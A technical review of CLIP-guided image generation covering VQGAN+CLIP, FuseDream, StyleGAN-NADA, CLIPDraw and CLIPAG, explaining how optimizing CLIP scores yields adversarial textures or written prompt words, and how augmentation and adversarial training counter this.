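Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision tools company, measured how far this kind of search could raise the CLIP score. The company had been running a drawing game scored by CLIP, in which more than 3,000 people drew a raccoon driving a tractor. The best drawing scored 0.425. An image made by VQGAN+CLIP for the same prompt scored 0.564, higher than any photograph-caption pair in a sample of a million.

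The comparison is unfair, as Roboflow points out, because CLIP both guided the image and scored it. The post's author found the program's pictures for this prompt "pretty good". But Freiberger and colleagues' meaningless pattern scored 0.54 or 0.55, so even allowing for differences between CLIP models, a score of 0.564 is not by itself evidence that the picture shows a raccoon.

Optimizing the CLIP score for longer did not reliably produce pictures that people preferred. In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) generated images for 72 combinations of subject and style, saved each image every 100 steps up to 1,000, and asked annotators which of the ten versions they liked best. The median choice was 400 steps, the length Crowson and colleagues used, and the most frequent choices were 100, 200 and 500. Picking at random would have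 given a median of about 550.

So people tended to prefer the earlier pictures, even though later steps normally bring the image and text vectors closer together. Liu and Chilton suggest that early images looked softer, while later ones had exaggerated contrast. The effect is modest, the annotators agreed only fairly well, and they were asked which picture they liked, not which fitted the prompt. Still, this is direct evidence that the CLIP score and people's preferences can diverge within a single run.

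Some flaws are set early in a run, and running longer can't repair them. Roboflow found that the composition settled within about 100 steps and recommended abandoning the run then if the composition was poor. Liu and Chilton found that the random starting point made a significant difference to quality. They compared nine starting points for each of 143 combinations, and annotators picked out some images as clearly better or worse than the rest, though they showed only slight agreement about which ones.

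### The human ratings

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images matched 12 prompts, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They compared VQGAN+CLIP with minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, and with the smaller GLIDE models that OpenAI had released. OpenAI had refused them access to the full models.

| System | Parameters | Image shown | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 227 million | The only one generated | 4.6 |
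| Released GLIDE, CLIP guidance | 941 million | Best of five | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 1.3 billion | Best of five | 2.7 |
| Released GLIDE, classifier-free guidance | 783 million | Best of five | 2.3 |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 prompts. Its average lead over CLIP-guided GLIDE was 1.3 points, with a standard error across prompts of about 0.26, so the small number of prompts alone doesn't explain the lead. The comparison also favored the other systems, because it showed the best of five images for them. In the normal model from the previous section, choosing the best of five would raise the average rating by about 1.2 standard deviations if the picker had the same taste as the raters.

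Crowson and colleagues don't state how many people rated each image. All 48 average ratings are multiples of one sixth, rounded to one decimal place, which suggests that each image received six ratings.

CLIP played no part in the ratings, so people should have given low ratings to an image full of meaningless texture, however high its CLIP score. But VQGAN+CLIP's images averaged at least 3.8 on every prompt. Moderate gradient optimization, with augmentation and a penalty, could evidently produce images that people accepted as matches.

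The result may not hold beyond these 12 prompts. Crowson and colleagues chose them using their experience with the models, although they say they didn't know beforehand how the models would do on each one. The prompts lean heavily towards art, with requests such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh", "pickled eggs, tempera on wood" and "effervescent hope". GLIDE often answered requests for art with something close to a photograph. When asked for rice farming by Hokusai, it drew clearly recognizable rice fields, but Crowson and colleagues thought little of them because they looked nothing like Hokusai's work. The systems might have ranked differently on prompts about ordinary scenes.

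The raters were also told to rank a poor-looking image that matched the prompt above a good-looking one that didn't. That is sensible for measuring the match, but it makes the 4.6 a poor measure of image quality. The result also doesn't apply to the full systems that OpenAI described in its papers. The full GLIDE has about 5 billion parameters, and the full DALL-E is larger. With the full GLIDE, OpenAI's evaluators preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, the reverse of the order here.

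Art prompts also make it harder to tell a good picture from an adversarial one. Swirling blue and yellow brushwork fits the prompt "in the style of van Gogh" but would be a fault in a picture of a traffic light. One check that didn't depend on CLIP suggests that the program can imitate an artist's style. Crowson and colleagues made six images in the manner of well-known artists and submitted them to Google's reverse image search, and each time the most similar image was a real painting by that artist.

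### Style phrases found by trial

Users soon discovered how to change the look of a picture by adding a few words to the prompt. The best-known addition was "rendered in unreal engine", which refers to software for making video games. A member of an online chat group run by the research collective EleutherAI discovered it several months after CLIP's release. According to ML Berkeley, the phrase probably works because many game images in CLIP's training data had it in their captions, so looking like one can raise a picture's score. Users later added an artist's name or "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where artists show their work. AI Weirdness' *My favorite nonexistent painter* describes getting better-looking pictures by crediting them to a painter whose work is plentiful online.

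Liu and Chilton examined such phrases more systematically, using prompts of the form "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE". Two annotators with art backgrounds rated how well the images conveyed 51 styles across 12 subjects, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ink wash painting scored highest. Successful styles often had a distinctive palette, texture or technique, which the program could apply across an image without getting the composition right. Dadaism, which is defined more by its ideas than by its look, averaged 1.42.

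Style phrases could add things the user had never wanted, because the search copied whatever CLIP associated with the words. "Unreal engine" tended to fill the picture with textured rocks and grass, regardless of the subject. "Mola", a Latin American textile art, turned people into fish, because a mola is also a fish. "Dark academia", a bookish internet fashion, often brought in a cartoon character with green hair, perhaps from the series *My Hero Academia*. One picture for "happiness" in the style of Dadaism had the letters "DADA" across it.

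The study didn't compare the same prompts with and without "unreal engine", so it doesn't establish whether the phrase improves pictures in general. Digital styles, which include "unreal engine", had the lowest average rating, 2.41, compared with 3.11 for styles from before the modern period. When Roboflow added the phrase to its raccoon prompt, the pictures were more vibrant but matched the prompt less well and contained stray walls and writing. The phrase is therefore better understood as a style instruction that competes with the rest of the prompt than as a way to improve quality.

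Liu and Chilton also advise users to focus on keywords rather than phrasing. They compared nine wordings of each prompt, such as "a painting of love in the abstract style" and "love. abstract art", and found no significant difference (p = 0.55). But agreement between their two annotators on which images stood out was barely above chance, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Another way to add a style is to give the program two prompts and add their losses. Crowson and colleagues found that using "a watercolor painting" and "a baseball game" as separate prompts gave much the same result as combining them in one sentence. Roboflow thought a single combined prompt looked better for its raccoon. Both observations are based on only a few pictures.

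### How widely people used it

Crowson and colleagues count more than a dozen commercial apps built on VQGAN+CLIP and over 10 million uses across a sample of commercial websites. The program needed no training and could run on a graphics card that Google lent out for free, but it was slow because every picture required hundreds of passes through CLIP and the decoder. On an Nvidia V100, a processor common in data centers, it took 188 seconds per image, compared with 16 for minDALL-E and 10 for the released version of GLIDE. Crowson and colleagues calculate that minDALL-E's faster generation would make up for its training cost after about 15,800 images.

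Crowson and colleagues present the 10 million uses as evidence that the method can handle varied requests from the public. The figure shows demand, but it doesn't measure how often the program succeeded, because users could discard any number of failures. They observed that users repeatedly reworked their prompts, and that many stopped a run early, edited the unfinished picture by hand to remove artifacts or unwanted objects, and restarted the search from the edited version.

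## FuseDream: images that score high and show the wrong thing

VQGAN+CLIP scored many randomly altered crops of each picture, and Crowson and colleagues said this helped by making the gradient steps steadier. In December 2021, Liu and colleagues gave a different reason for scoring altered copies. While building FuseDream, a program that steers BigGAN with CLIP, they found that a search could greatly raise a picture's CLIP score while hardly changing what it showed. Averaging the score over altered copies made this much harder.

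### A photograph and a dog

Liu and colleagues first attacked an ordinary photograph with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This method calculates how the CLIP score changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the score. After this single step, the photograph looked almost the same but had a much higher CLIP score.

FuseDream then reports an experiment with BigGAN. It started from a latent code that produced a picture of a dog and adjusted the code to raise the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture was still a dog, with slightly different colors, so the run would have counted as a success by score alone.

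Each of the two demonstrations used a single starting picture, so they show that this failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Why tiny changes add up

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also proposed an explanation for why it works. Let $x$ be the image's pixel values and $g_i$ the slope of the score $S$ with respect to value number $i$. For a small change $\delta$,

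$$S(x+\delta)\approx S(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest gain comes from setting $\delta_i=\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(g_i)$, which makes every term positive:

$$S(x+\delta)-S(x)\approx\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528}|g_i|$$

The sum has one term for each number in a ViT-B/32 input image. If $\epsilon$ is 1/255 of the range from dark to bright, a single step on the usual 256-level scale, the slopes need an average size of only 0.00017 to raise the score by 0.1. With a slope of that size, changing one value from fully dark to fully bright would move the score by less than 0.0002. Small changes to all the values can together raise the score by more than the gap that often separates a right caption from a wrong one.

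Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography". A linear model responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger. Here, a faint adversarial texture lines up with the gradient of CLIP's score and affects the score more than the visible subject does.

The linear formula is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image-recognition networks behave less linearly between an image and its FGSM version than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption, which is a good reason to distrust the formula's exact numbers. But many small contributions can still add up when the score doesn't rise in a straight line, and a search that recalculates the gradient after every small step can follow a curve.

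The arithmetic also doesn't apply directly to the dog. That search could change only BigGAN's code, which has far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so it could not produce every possible pixel pattern. A change to the code alters all the pixels together, for instance by shifting the colors, and some of these joint changes evidently lined up with the slopes of CLIP's score. Liu and colleagues describe the search as stuck near its starting point. To turn the dog into a cat, it may have had to pass through in-between animals that scored lower than a slightly recolored dog.

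### Fort's attacks

Stanislav Fort had found similar weaknesses within about a week of CLIP's release. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort (2021) used CLIP to sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes by comparing each one with the class names. CLIP got 87.37 percent right. Fort then changed the pixels by gradient steps towards a wrong class, and usually needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP give that class a probability above 90 percent. The altered photographs looked much like the originals.

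These flips don't necessarily involve very high scores. At CLIP's learned scale, a lead of 0.022 over a single rival is enough for a 90 percent probability, and the attack can gain part of that lead by lowering the rival's score. FuseDream's attack on the photograph is more relevant to image generation because it raised the score itself.

Fort also tested whether the attacks depended on the exact wording. An airplane image altered so that CLIP labeled it "frog" was labeled "toad" when he changed the list of class names. Another airplane, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although such descriptions worked much less reliably. He took this as a sign that, to CLIP, the altered image resembles the whole concept. Scoring a text-to-image system's finished picture against a reworded prompt would therefore be a weak check, because the false match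 may well survive the rewording.

In *Pixels still beat text*, posted that March, Fort pasted stickers with handwritten class names onto the photographs. When each sticker showed the correct name, CLIP classified all 10,000 test images correctly, but a barely visible change to the pixels could still flip the result to another class. The attack worked almost as well when he left the sticker's pixels unchanged (in one example, the target class got a probability of 96 percent instead of 98), but it often failed when he changed only the sticker's pixels.

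One of Fort's later trials suggests that the patterns can be fragile because they depend on the picture around them. He altered a sticker's pixels to make CLIP label the image an automobile, then moved the sticker onto other photographs. In the examples he shows, CLIP once again labeled the photographs by what was actually in them.

### AugCLIP

Liu and colleagues made use of this fragility. They replaced the CLIP score with AugCLIP, its average over random alterations of the image:

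$$S_{\text{Aug}}(T,I)=\mathbb{E}_{I'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I)}\big[S(T,I')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the text, $I$ is the image, and $I'$ is a randomly altered copy of $I$, drawn from $\pi(\cdot\mid I)$. The alterations shift the image, resize it, change its colors or blank out part of it.

A fragile pattern fails when CLIP's score is averaged over shifted copies of the image. Suppose the slopes of the score alternate between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, and a faint checkerboard that matches them adds 0.1 to the score. If the image moves by one pixel and the slopes stay where they are, every brightened pixel lands where it should have been darkened, and the checkerboard subtracts 0.1. Averaged over many shifts, the checkerboard gains nothing. Real textures are less regular, but the same cancellation tends to reduce any gain that depends on exact alignment. A cat's ears and whiskers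 are still there after a small shift, so a picture of a cat keeps most of its score in most of the copies.

AugCLIP resisted the FGSM attack on the photograph. In BigGAN, a search that maximized AugCLIP, starting from the same dog image, quickly produced a white cat.

The most useful finding is that maximizing AugCLIP raised the plain CLIP score about as much as maximizing the plain score directly, but maximizing the plain score did not raise AugCLIP in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' example, both searches greatly increased the plain CLIP score for "A photo of a cat", but the AugCLIP search produced a cat and the plain search produced a dog. AugCLIP can distinguish the two images, unlike the plain score, because the cat scores well in nearly every altered copy, while the dog scores well mainly in the one view that the search optimized.

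AugCLIP scores also fail to reflect some visible flaws. For prompts with two objects, Liu and colleagues built a version of FuseDream that pastes one generated image onto another. For "An elephant on top of a roof", a result with an obvious seam around the pasted image had about the same AugCLIP score as a smoothly blended one. They had to add a separate measure of visual consistency to remove the seam.

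FuseDream also argues that the alterations do no harm because CLIP's training images already varied in color, viewpoint and position. This is reasonable for shifts and color changes, but less convincing for blanked-out rectangles, which few web pictures contain and CLIP's training didn't add.

### Steadier steps or a different target

Averaging over augmented views changes the score being maximized, because it lowers the value of pictures that score well in only one view. Crowson and colleagues describe augmentation as making each update steadier. If that were its only effect, a search without it should mostly be erratic and have trouble raising its score. FuseDream's search without augmentation raised the score effectively but ended with the wrong picture, so steadier updates on the same score would not have helped.

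The two accounts are compatible. If the score fluctuates sharply between similar images, its gradient changes abruptly, and the search can also be drawn to false maxima. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations, which helps with both problems. Liu and colleagues mention this smoothing too, but the dog is evidence for their further point that a search without it can reach a high score and still produce the wrong image.

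### Ten thousand starting points

AugCLIP still has local maxima where a gradient search can get stuck, so FuseDream chooses its starting point carefully. It draws 10,000 random codes, using BigGAN's 1,000 ImageNet classes for the part of the code that sets the object, and keeps the $k$ codes whose images have the highest AugCLIP scores. In practice $k$ is at most 15. The program then generates its image from a weighted mix:

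$$\xi=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\xi_i$$

The weights $w_i$ all start at $1/k$, and the Adam optimizer adjusts both the weights and the codes $\xi_i$ for 1,000 steps. Changing a weight moves the whole mix towards or away from one of the chosen codes, so the search can escape a local maximum that it would not leave through small changes to a single code.

With about ten candidates per class, a search for a cat would normally start from images of cats, so it would rarely have to make the difficult change from a dog to a cat.

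Liu and colleagues compared starting strategies on four prompts, including "An armchair in the shape of an avocado". Drawing 10,000 candidates and keeping more of them gave high AugCLIP scores and the best-looking pictures, and higher-scoring pictures tended to fit the text better. When they filled the class part of the code with random numbers instead of a real class, the result was still clearly noise after optimization. These are judgments by eye on a few examples.

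### Results on MS-COCO

Liu and colleagues generated images for 30,000 MS-COCO captions and reported FID, Inception Score and R-precision. R-precision is how often a model picks an image's own caption over 99 unrelated ones. They calculated it once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model. The FuseDream results use the 256-pixel version of BigGAN.

| Images | FID | Inception Score | R-precision with CLIP | R-precision with the older model |
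|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 6.09 | 34.88 | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| DM-GAN, a text-to-image GAN | 27.34 | 32.32 | 65.5% | 91.9% |
| Big Sleep | 66.46 | 13.32 | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, 5 codes kept | 21.16 | 34.26 | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| FuseDream, 10 codes kept | 21.89 | 34.67 | 98.5% | 66.1% |

CLIP matched Big Sleep's images to their captions more often than it matched the real photographs to theirs, but the older model matched only 29 percent of Big Sleep's images correctly. Much of what raised the CLIP score apparently did little to help a different model match the images. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the older model was built for ordinary photographs and Big Sleep's images are often surreal.

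FuseDream did far better on this comparison. With the older model, its images scored within 3 points of real photographs, which suggests that many of them matched their captions. Its 98.5 percent with CLIP does not prove that its images matched better than photographs did, because FuseDream had optimized a CLIP-based score. DM-GAN shows the same bias in reverse, since it was trained to score well with the older model. It beat real photographs with that model but fell well below them with CLIP.

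FuseDream's best FID was 21.16, the lowest in the comparison, but DF-GAN was close behind at 21.42. FuseDream's high Inception Score is partly due to BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, the same dataset the Inception network was trained to classify. Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we don't know how well people thought the images matched the prompts.

### StyleGAN-NADA: when the generator can change too

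FuseDream's dog was the wrong animal but still looked realistic, because FuseDream left BigGAN itself unchanged. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) had already reported in August what happens when the generator is changed. It started with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic pictures of one kind of subject, such as faces or dogs, and used CLIP to retrain the model for a new subject described only in words.

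Training the generator only to raise the CLIP score of its output led to adversarial solutions, in which it added pixel-level perturbations that raised the score without producing the new subject. With further training, its images also collapsed towards a single region of CLIP's space, because repeating one high-scoring picture scores as well as producing a varied set. In the side-by-side comparisons, this loss gave no meaningful results for any subject or requested change.

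Gal and colleagues replaced it with a loss based on directions. They kept a frozen copy of the original generator, fed both copies the same code $w$, and compared the change in the image with the change in the text:

$$\Delta T=E_T(t_{\text{target}})-E_T(t_{\text{source}})$$

$$\Delta I=E_I(G_{\text{train}}(w))-E_I(G_{\text{frozen}}(w))$$

$$L=1-\cos(\Delta I,\Delta T)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks, and the two texts might be "Dog" and "Cat". The embedding of every dog image has to move in the direction from "Dog" to "Cat". If all the dog images turned into the same picture, their embeddings would have to move in different directions to reach it, and the loss would be high. Adversarial perturbations also become harder to learn, because they have to work for an endless supply of different starting images. This loss requires a gain across many pictures, whereas FuseDream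 requires one across many views of a single picture.

Human judges supported the result. Gal and colleagues turned a dog generator into a cat generator, then had 218 people choose the higher-quality cat from pairs of images, collecting 1,200 judgments. Their generator was trained on no cat photographs, yet it beat most of the rival methods trained on 5 or 10. Retraining alone still produced some dogs and in-between animals, so they needed an extra network to steer the codes towards the cats.

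Another way to restrict the search is to limit what it can draw. In *CLIPVG*, Song, Shao and colleagues (2023) edited pictures by converting them into colored shapes and using CLIP's gradient to adjust each shape's outline and color. Each shape has only one color, so the search can't fill it with a fine adversarial texture. They found this almost as effective as adding a large image generator, though they based the comparison on example pictures.

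### Training CLIP to resist the patterns

All these methods leave CLIP as it is and restrict the search. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, changed CLIP instead, through adversarial training. For each training image they looked for a small perturbation that lowered its match with its own caption, then adjusted the image network to restore the match:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\Big[1-\cos\big(E_{I,\theta}(x+\delta),\,E_T(t)\big)\Big]$$

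The text network stayed fixed. A perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by about 1/255, the same as in the FGSM calculation above. In the linear approximation, the worst perturbation of length $r$ lowers the score by $r\,\|g\|$, where $\|g\|$ is the length of the vector of slopes. Training against such perturbations therefore shrinks the slopes, except where CLIP needs them to recognize the content.

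The effect is visible in the gradients. Ganz and Elad calculated how each pixel should change to fit a given text. The resulting pictures were meaningless and blocky with ordinary CLIP, but they contained recognizable features of the thing described when the retrained model, which they also call CLIPAG, was used. Researchers had seen the same effect in image classifiers trained this way.

Ganz and Elad then compared the two as guiding encoders, the models whose score a program optimizes. They ran CLIPDraw, which draws with colored curves, on 100 artistic prompts. They then used two other CLIP models, ConvNext and ViT-H/14, as scoring encoders to identify each drawing's prompt among the 100.

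| Guiding encoder | Augmentation | Correct with ConvNext | Correct with ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time, so the scoring encoders did little better than chance at matching prompts to the drawings made with ordinary CLIP and no augmentation. CLIPAG did considerably better without augmentation, but not as well as ordinary CLIP with it. This weakens Ganz and Elad's claim that CLIPAG removes the need for such techniques. Both scoring encoders are also CLIP models, so they may share some of the guiding encoders' errors.

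CLIPAG could also make pictures without an image generator, by starting from blurry blobs of color and changing the pixels directly over 1,000 steps. Many of the results are recognizable scenes, which the same procedure usually doesn't produce with ordinary CLIP. On 100 MS-COCO captions, the pictures had an average ViT-H/14 score of 0.368, compared with 0.334 for VQGAN+CLIP. Their FID over 30,000 captions was worse than DALL-E's, at 42.3 compared with 27.5. Ganz and Elad suspect this is because CLIPAG tends to produce colorful, cartoonish pictures.

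This procedure still relies on random crops and alterations. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) takes the need for such augmentation as a sign that gradients from a single view carry too little information to produce realistic images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) have since developed another form of adversarial training for CLIP's image network, mainly to protect systems such as LLaVA that use it to process pictures.

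Adversarial training did not remove every shortcut. A picture of "a vibrant fiesta" made with CLIPAG's gradients contained an attempt at the word "fiesta", and another picture contained "town" and "tower", both from its prompt. Large letters remain legible after a small shift or a change of color, so neither augmentation nor training against faint perturbations does much to keep the search from producing them.

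## CLIPDraw and a CLIP-judged drawing contest: prompt words written into the picture

CLIPDraw, released in June 2021, draws with colored curves and adjusts them to raise the CLIP score. Its random crops and tilts kept meaningless patterns out of the drawings, but words from the prompt still turned up in some of them. Players of an online game that ranked drawings by CLIP score had found the same weakness earlier that year. They could place high by writing out the prompt.

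### Drawing with curves

In *CLIPDraw*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) wanted simple drawings of recognizable things instead of realistic pictures. According to a blog post also titled *CLIPDraw*, the inspiration was Skribbl.io, a web game in which players have a few seconds to draw a word for others to guess.

A CLIPDraw picture starts as random curves on a white background. Each curve has three to five control points that set its path, plus a thickness, a color and an opacity. A differentiable drawing program turns the curves into pixels, so the gradient of the CLIP score can reach all of these numbers. At each step, CLIPDraw makes $D$ copies of the picture, tilts each one at random as if seen from a different angle, and takes a random crop. It then adjusts the curves to reduce the loss

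$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{d=1}^{D}\cos\big(E_I(A_d(R(\theta))),\,E_T(t)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the numbers that describe the curves, $R$ draws the curves, $A_d$ is the random tilt and crop for copy $d$, and $t$ is the prompt. $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks.

A picture usually takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card. With 256 curves, the search adjusts between 2,816 and 3,840 numbers, compared with 150,528 for the pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

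The number of curves also limits the detail. With 16 curves, the Eiffel Tower came out as a few straight lines. With 32 or 64, it began to look three-dimensional, and higher counts added background and shading.

### Curves, pixels and BigGAN

Frans and colleagues ran four methods on the same prompts for 250 steps each. The CLIPDraw runs used 256 curves, and those with augmentation used 8 altered copies per step.

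| What the search adjusts | Augmentation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | Yes | Varied, recognizable drawings |
| Pixels | Yes | Interesting textures, but no coherent shapes or colors |
| BigGAN's latent code | As in Big Sleep | Detailed pictures, but failures on prompts beyond BigGAN's range |
| Curves | No | High scores, but nonsense to people |

The last row shows that drawing with curves does not by itself prevent adversarial images. A curve can't reproduce a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel, but small changes to around 3,000 numbers can still add up, as they do with pixels. The pixel run shows that augmentation wasn't enough by itself either, and only curves and augmentation together gave recognizable drawings. Frans and colleagues didn't test pixels without augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show how much augmentation helped the pixel run.

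They judged the results by eye and published no scores for the four methods. But they selected examples only for the other parts of the paper, so these pictures are less likely to be unusually good or bad. Ganz and Elad's later test supports the same conclusion. Other CLIP models could hardly ever match a CLIPDraw picture to its prompt when it had been drawn without augmentation.

### Words among the strokes

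The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in its top right corner. The one for "Third Eye" has words resembling "third" and "eye" scattered across it, and the one for "Hashtag" contains the word "hashtag" many times. When Frans and colleagues entered "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by something like "CLIPDRAW".

Some drawings matched a prompt in several ways at once, and written words were one of those ways. "Fast Food" produced hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. For "a painting of a starry night sky", the program drew the sky in a painterly style and added a painter and a canvas with swirls like those in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The loss rewards anything that raises the cosine similarity, even when the drawing already matches the prompt well. Adding the word "Yeti" to the corner of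 a drawing can therefore help even if the yeti is already easy to recognize.

Frans and colleagues chose these drawings to illustrate the behavior. They call it a tendency but don't report how many drawings contained words.

### Why augmentation leaves words in place

Unlike adversarial textures, lettering doesn't depend on exact alignment, so "Yeti" is still legible when the picture tilts or shifts.

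Suppose the word adds 0.04 to the CLIP score of each copy in which it is legible, and it is legible in six of the eight copies. The average gain is 0.03, so augmentation has removed only a quarter of the benefit. Augmentation removed all of the benefit from the fine checkerboard in the previous section, because the gains and losses canceled out.

Random crops may even make the program more likely to repeat a word. If a crop has a 60 percent chance of including any given copy of "eye", it has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of four copies, assuming the four are independent. This could be why the words in "Third Eye" are scattered, although Frans and colleagues don't explain it.

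Limiting CLIPDraw to curves also does little to keep prompt words out of the picture. Curves are bad at fine texture but well suited to letters, which people also write in strokes. The word "Yeti" needs only about eight of the 256 strokes.

A left-right flip disrupts written words more, because most words are hard to read when mirrored. CLIPDraw didn't use flips, but VQGAN+CLIP did. If the program flips half the copies and the mirrored word adds nothing to their score, the word still raises the average score by half as much as it would without flips. That may explain how the letters "DADA" remained in one of Liu and Chilton's pictures.

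### Penalizing "Words and text"

Frans and colleagues also tried to steer drawings away from unwanted content with negative prompts. The program lowers the score for a second text $t^-$ while raising the score for the prompt. For one altered copy with image vector $x$, it maximizes

$$\cos(x,E_T(t))-0.3\cdot\cos(x,E_T(t^-))$$

CLIPDraw drew "Hashtag" again from the same random curves, with "Words and text" as the negative prompt. The new drawing had fewer words and showed a group of faces like those on social media.

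The formula helps explain why the words became less common without necessarily disappearing. Adding a word still improves the overall score if it raises the prompt's score by more than 0.3 times what it adds to the score for "Words and text". For example, a word that adds 0.04 to the prompt's score improves the overall score as long as it adds less than about 0.13 to the "Words and text" score.

Negative prompts were also unreliable. Many had almost no effect, and Frans and colleagues found none that consistently improved the drawings, even after trying general ones such as "a low-quality drawing". The penalty relies on CLIP's score for whether a picture contains words, and a gradient search could in principle lower that score while leaving the words legible to people.

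### Paint.wtf: players write the prompt

The drawing game was Paint.wtf, the source of the raccoon drawings that Roboflow later compared with VQGAN+CLIP. Roboflow built it with the company Booste soon after CLIP came out. Roboflow's *How we built Paint.wtf, an AI that judges your art* (2021) explains how it worked. Roboflow wrote the first ten prompts, and GPT-2, an early language model, generated thousands more, which people then checked. Players drew prompts such as "a shark in a barrel" in a simple drawing program on the website, and submitted more than 100,000 drawings in the first week.

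One of the first things players discovered was that they could rank fairly high by writing the prompt on the canvas. They didn't need gradients, access to CLIP's networks or drawing skill to do this.

Even a rare trick is likely to appear among thousands of entries, just as a rare flaw is likely to appear in a large pool of DALL-E images. A leaderboard then shows everyone the high-scoring entries, so other players can copy them.

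Roboflow responded by penalizing writing. The game also scored each drawing against the text "An image that contains handwriting" and reduced the drawing's result if this score was higher than its score for the prompt. According to Business Record's *Notebook*, the team built the game in 36 hours and added the penalty once they realized that the model recognized text.

Written words raise a drawing's score for the prompt as well as its score for the handwriting text, so this test is less likely to catch the players who gain the most from writing. If a page of writing scored 0.30 for the handwriting text, the game would penalize it if it scored 0.28 for the prompt, but not if it scored 0.32. The penalty can also affect honest drawings. Roboflow said the penalty needed careful tuning because some good drawings contained harmless text, such as a "fabulous monster" on the cover of *Vogue*. The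 company didn't report how many written entries the penalty caught or how many honest ones it affected.

Product Hunt's *The makers behind paint.wtf* lists the game under January 2021. If players discovered the trick soon afterward, they found it before OpenAI published its own account in March.

### The apple labeled "iPod"

OpenAI's researchers called the trick a typographic attack. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and proposing these attacks as a research direction. They put handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that the labels often changed how CLIP classified them. OpenAI pointed out in *Multimodal neurons*, its announcement of the research, that such an attack needs only pen and paper.

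The best-known example is a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod". Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, repeated the test with a later CLIP model. It had three possible answers:

| Label on the apple | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
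| "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

If the later model also had a logit scale of 100, 99.98 percent against 0.02 percent corresponds to a cosine similarity difference of 0.085. The "pizza" label failed, but it still brought the cosine similarity for "pizza" within about 0.03 of that for "Granny Smith". As with Fort's attacks, the percentages don't show how much a label raised the score for its own word.

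Goh and colleagues also tested the attack automatically by printing a word eight times at fixed positions on a photograph. A photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it scored 95.5 percent for "iPod" and 0.2 percent for "meerkat". A photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" printed over it scored 83.7 percent for "pizza".

They then tested some of these texts on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, using classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class.

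| Target class | Printed text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues had searched for short texts that worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. But neither "meow" nor the dollar signs name their target classes, so associated text can be enough. Checking a generated picture only for words from its prompt would therefore miss some cases.

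### Why written words raise the score

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP learns to recognize writing because the text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. For example, if the caption of a cereal box photograph includes the brand name, the letters on the box may be CLIP's best clue for matching the two, and the training loss doesn't penalize using them.

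Materzyńska and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis and did not test it by training a CLIP model on pictures without text. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly attributes the attacks to captions that repeat the visible words instead of describing the picture.

Goh and colleagues found a likely mechanism in CLIP's image network, where many neurons respond both to pictures of something and to its written name. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the color yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The spider neuron can therefore move the image vector towards the text vector for "spider" whether the picture contains a spider or only the word.

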